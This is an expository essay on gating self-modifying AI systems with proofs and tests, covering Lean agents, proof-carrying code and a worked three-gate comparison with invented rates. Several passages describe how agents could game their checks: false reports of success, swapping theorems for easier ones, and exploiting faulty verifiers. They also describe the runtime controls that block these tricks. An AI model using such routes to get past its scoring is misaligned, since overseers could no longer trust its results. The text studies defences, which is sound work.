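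In *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization*, Singh, Feng and Saha (2026) use a language model to rewrite functions so that they delay a calculation until something needs its result, which saves time if nothing ever does. A rewrite is accepted only if a tool called Alive2 proves that the function behaves as before, although Alive2 checks loops only up to a limited number of repeats. The researchers found no changes in behaviour, but the programs took 97% longer on average than those from Wyvern, a hand-designed optimiser for the same task, and only 9.8% of them ran faster.

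The paper's figures indicate that the model was slow because it proposed fewer changes than Wyvern, not because the checks rejected good ones. Only 19 programs failed the checks at first, 17 of them purely because of syntax errors, and the model repaired all 19 in two to nine rounds. Singh and colleagues suggest that the proof requirement made the model cautious, but the model had learned from Wyvern's output without any feedback from Alive2.

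### Failed proofs that become tests

When STOKE's prover finds that two programs differ, it produces an input on which they give different results. STOKE adds this input to its tests, so the same mistake never reaches the prover again. Computer scientists call the general method counterexample-guided synthesis.

Suppose the specification requires a program that returns the larger of two numbers, x and y, and the only test so far is x = 3, y = 1. The proposer suggests "return x", which passes. The prover then finds a counterexample, x = 1 and y = 2, which becomes the second test. The next suggestion, "return y", fails the original test, so the system rejects it without calling the prover. A third suggestion, "return x if x is larger, otherwise return y", passes both tests, and the prover confirms it for all numbers.

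When the proposer is a language model, the counterexample can go straight into its next prompt (*From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation*, 2025). In *ExVerus*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use counterexamples this way to repair failed proofs about Rust programs. They report a higher success rate at a lower cost than the best earlier proof generator based on language models. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026), agents had to work out a text pattern from examples. Counterexamples improved their results substantially, especially when the verifier supplied them in clusters.

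A model can also get feedback on its reasoning. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) asks a model for a step-by-step proof of whichever condition failed. It then translates the steps into logic, checks each one separately and tells the model which step was wrong.

A counterexample shows that the candidate lacks the property, whereas a missing proof leaves the question open. But a prover that runs out of time produces neither a proof nor a counterexample. The method also works only for properties that a single case can refute, such as "this routine always sorts correctly", which one wrong answer would disprove. No single task can refute a claim about averages, such as "this tool helps the agent on average".

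### Code that arrives with its proof

George Necula's 1997 paper *Proof-carrying code* applied a similar division of labour to software from strangers. The recipient publishes a safety policy, such as "read only the memory you have been given". The supplier sends a program with a proof that it obeys the policy, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. The supplier does the hard work of finding the proof, and can write the program in any way that it can prove obeys the policy. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) builds on Necula's work to make commitments that AI agents cannot break.

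In a self-modifying system, the proposer plays the role of the supplier and the gate plays the role of the receiving computer. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write new tools for themselves as Lean programs. Each program declares the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or fetching web pages. When the agent next starts, the system checks the program against this declaration and lets it use only the access that the agent already has. For example, an agent that often counts the unfinished items in a project can write a tool to do it, but the tool can go online only if the agent already can.

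The agent's abilities can grow this way while its permissions stay the same. A Lean proof shows that the check admits only programs made from approved components, but the proof covers only the components that a program names directly. The researchers do not claim that the tools are useful or that the code an agent writes is correct. An agent can still do harm within its permissions, for example by copying a secret key into a file it is allowed to publish.

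Another option is to prove a checker correct and use it to examine each result, so that the program producing the results needs no proof. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) does this for parts of its compilers. The checker can reject correct results as well as wrong ones, so the researchers also generated tests to find rejections, and an agent repaired the causes.

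### Lean agents that rewrite their own methods

The self-modifying agents of Li and colleagues (not the group that worked on Grothendieck's constant) look for proofs in Lean. An agent can rewrite its prompts, its tools, its whole procedure for finding proofs and its procedure for modifying itself, but not the runtime, which checks the proofs, keeps the scores and manages the practice problems.

The runtime ignores an agent's own report of success and checks each proof again against the original statement. It rejects unfinished proofs and any command that could replace the theorem with an easier one. The agents' code runs in a separate process on a copy of the files, and the runtime reverses or rejects any change to protected files.

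The initial agent made one attempt at each proof and never tried to repair it. Over 15 generations, the system added up to three new agents per generation. It also replaced practice problems that every agent in a generation could solve, often with harder ones. The initial agent solved 12.7% of 244 separate competition-style problems, and the best later agent solved 45.1%. In a second run, where the practice problems never changed, the better of the two agents that the researchers tested solved 32.0%.

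Progress was uneven, and one agent from the ninth generation solved only 11.9%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the advantage of changing the practice problems could be partly luck. The best agent was still far behind Goedel-Architect, which solved 99.2% with a hand-designed procedure and a different language model.

In this system, Lean checks proofs of theorems, but nobody proves that a new agent is better than its parent. New agents join an archive and become parents under much the same rules as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The system judges agents by test scores, which are unusually trustworthy because a wrong proof gets no credit. An agent can still score well just because it suits the practice problems.

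Most of the successful changes made better use of the checker. The agents learned to send Lean's error messages back to the language model, to limit the number of repairs, and to confirm that a lemma exists before using it. They also came to rely on native_decide, a command that settles a statement by compiling and running a program. Proofs that use it depend on Lean's compiler as well as its small kernel, so more code has to be trusted.

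### The price of a checker that cannot change

A fixed checker can block useful changes. One of the Lean agents added a tool for looking up lemmas so it could split theorems into smaller parts. The tool had to start other programs, which the runtime forbids. The agent's successor removed the tool and solved only 13% of its practice problems. The ban presumably makes tampering harder, but it also ended a promising line of search.

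A fixed checker also limits how much faster the system can get. If checking takes 20% of the computation, improving everything else can never make the whole system more than five times as fast. The Gödel machine avoids this limit because it can rewrite its own checker.

A candidate cannot weaken a checker it has no way to change, but any existing mistakes in the checker remain until someone fixes them. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a self-improving research agent whose kernel rejects any edit that changes even one byte of a protected file. The agent also has no access to the scoring programs or the hidden test data. Even so, two of the verifiers written by the human operator were exploitable for a full iteration before the operator corrected them. The system holds any change with a suspiciously large gain for review. This is sensible because the gain may come from a fault in the scoring.

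The trusted part isn't always small. For Eisenach and colleagues, it includes Lean's kernel and compiler, six short files of C code, the Linux kernel, several other programs and the service that supplies the language model. Keeping all of this unchanged for years would be impractical, since Linux and Lean both need security fixes.

A system can instead set different requirements for changes to different parts of itself. It could accept changes to its working methods based on test results, but accept a new checker only with a proof that the old one would have allowed everything the new one allows. Davis used proofs of this kind to extend Milawa's proof checker.

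Much else can improve while the checker stays fixed. In *Djinnlang* (2026), coding agents worked until their programs passed a verifier. They also built tools for dividing a large program among several agents and merging the results, and none of these tools had to be trusted.

### Three gates on the same 1,000 candidates

Suppose a proposer generates 1,000 candidates, of which 100 improve performance and 900 do not. In both groups, one candidate in five breaches a safety condition, such as a ban on deleting records. Assume the following rates, which are invented:

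- The system finds a proof of improvement for 10% of the candidates that improve performance, whether or not they breach the condition.
- Performance tests accept 80% of the candidates that improve performance and 5% of the others. They do not detect breaches.
- The system finds a proof of safety for half of the candidates that meet the condition, and for none that breach it.

In this table, a good change improves performance and meets the safety condition. A bad change also meets the condition but does not improve performance. Any accepted candidate that breaches the condition counts as a breach, even if it improves performance.

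| Gate | Good changes | Bad changes | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of improvement | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Tests only | 64 | 36 | 25 |
| Proof of safety, then tests of performance | 32 | 18 | 0 |

The combined gate accepts four times as many good changes as the proof of improvement does, and half as many as tests alone do. It avoids every breach as long as its axioms are true. It still accepts 18 bad changes, a number the system could reduce with stricter tests and an error budget.

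The proof of improvement allows two safety breaches because the specification covers only performance. Adding the safety condition to the specification would prevent them, but the system would then have to prove both properties, so it would accept at most eight changes.

The combined gate does well here because safety is easier to prove than improvement. If the system could prove safety for only 12.5% of the candidates that meet the condition, the combined gate would accept eight good changes, no more than a gate that requires proof of improvement. For edits to the weights of a large language model, the share it could prove safe might be close to zero.

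Better tests could also change which gate is best. If the tests-only gate added a check that caught 90% of breaches without rejecting any safe candidates, it would still accept 64 good changes but only two or three breaches. It would then be the best of the three gates if people could notice and undo the breaches, but not if a single breach could delete the only copy of important records.

Changes that help in one place and do damage in another are common. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), an agent proposed lasting changes to its own behaviour after failures, and a gate rejected 383 of them after replaying earlier cases. Of those, 211 (55%) had improved the case that prompted them but made protected behaviour worse. A gate that tested only the original failure would have accepted all 211. The replays covered at most two protected cases per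 round, so they may have missed other harmful changes. The replays were tests, not proofs, and performance still declined as individually approved changes accumulated.

Some projects already use proofs and tests together. For security software written by AI agents, *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) requires proofs, tests with known answers, and trials against independent programs such as OpenSSH. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a system in which every new capability must pass tests fixed in advance, and a machine-checked proof covers a model of the safety-critical core.

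The order of the checks affects how many proof searches the system runs, but not which changes it accepts. If the combined gate tests performance first, only the 125 candidates that pass need a proof search, instead of all 1,000. STOKE tests first for this reason, and can do so safely because it runs its candidates in a sandbox. If a candidate could do harm during the test itself, the system has to prove safety first, which takes all 1,000 searches.
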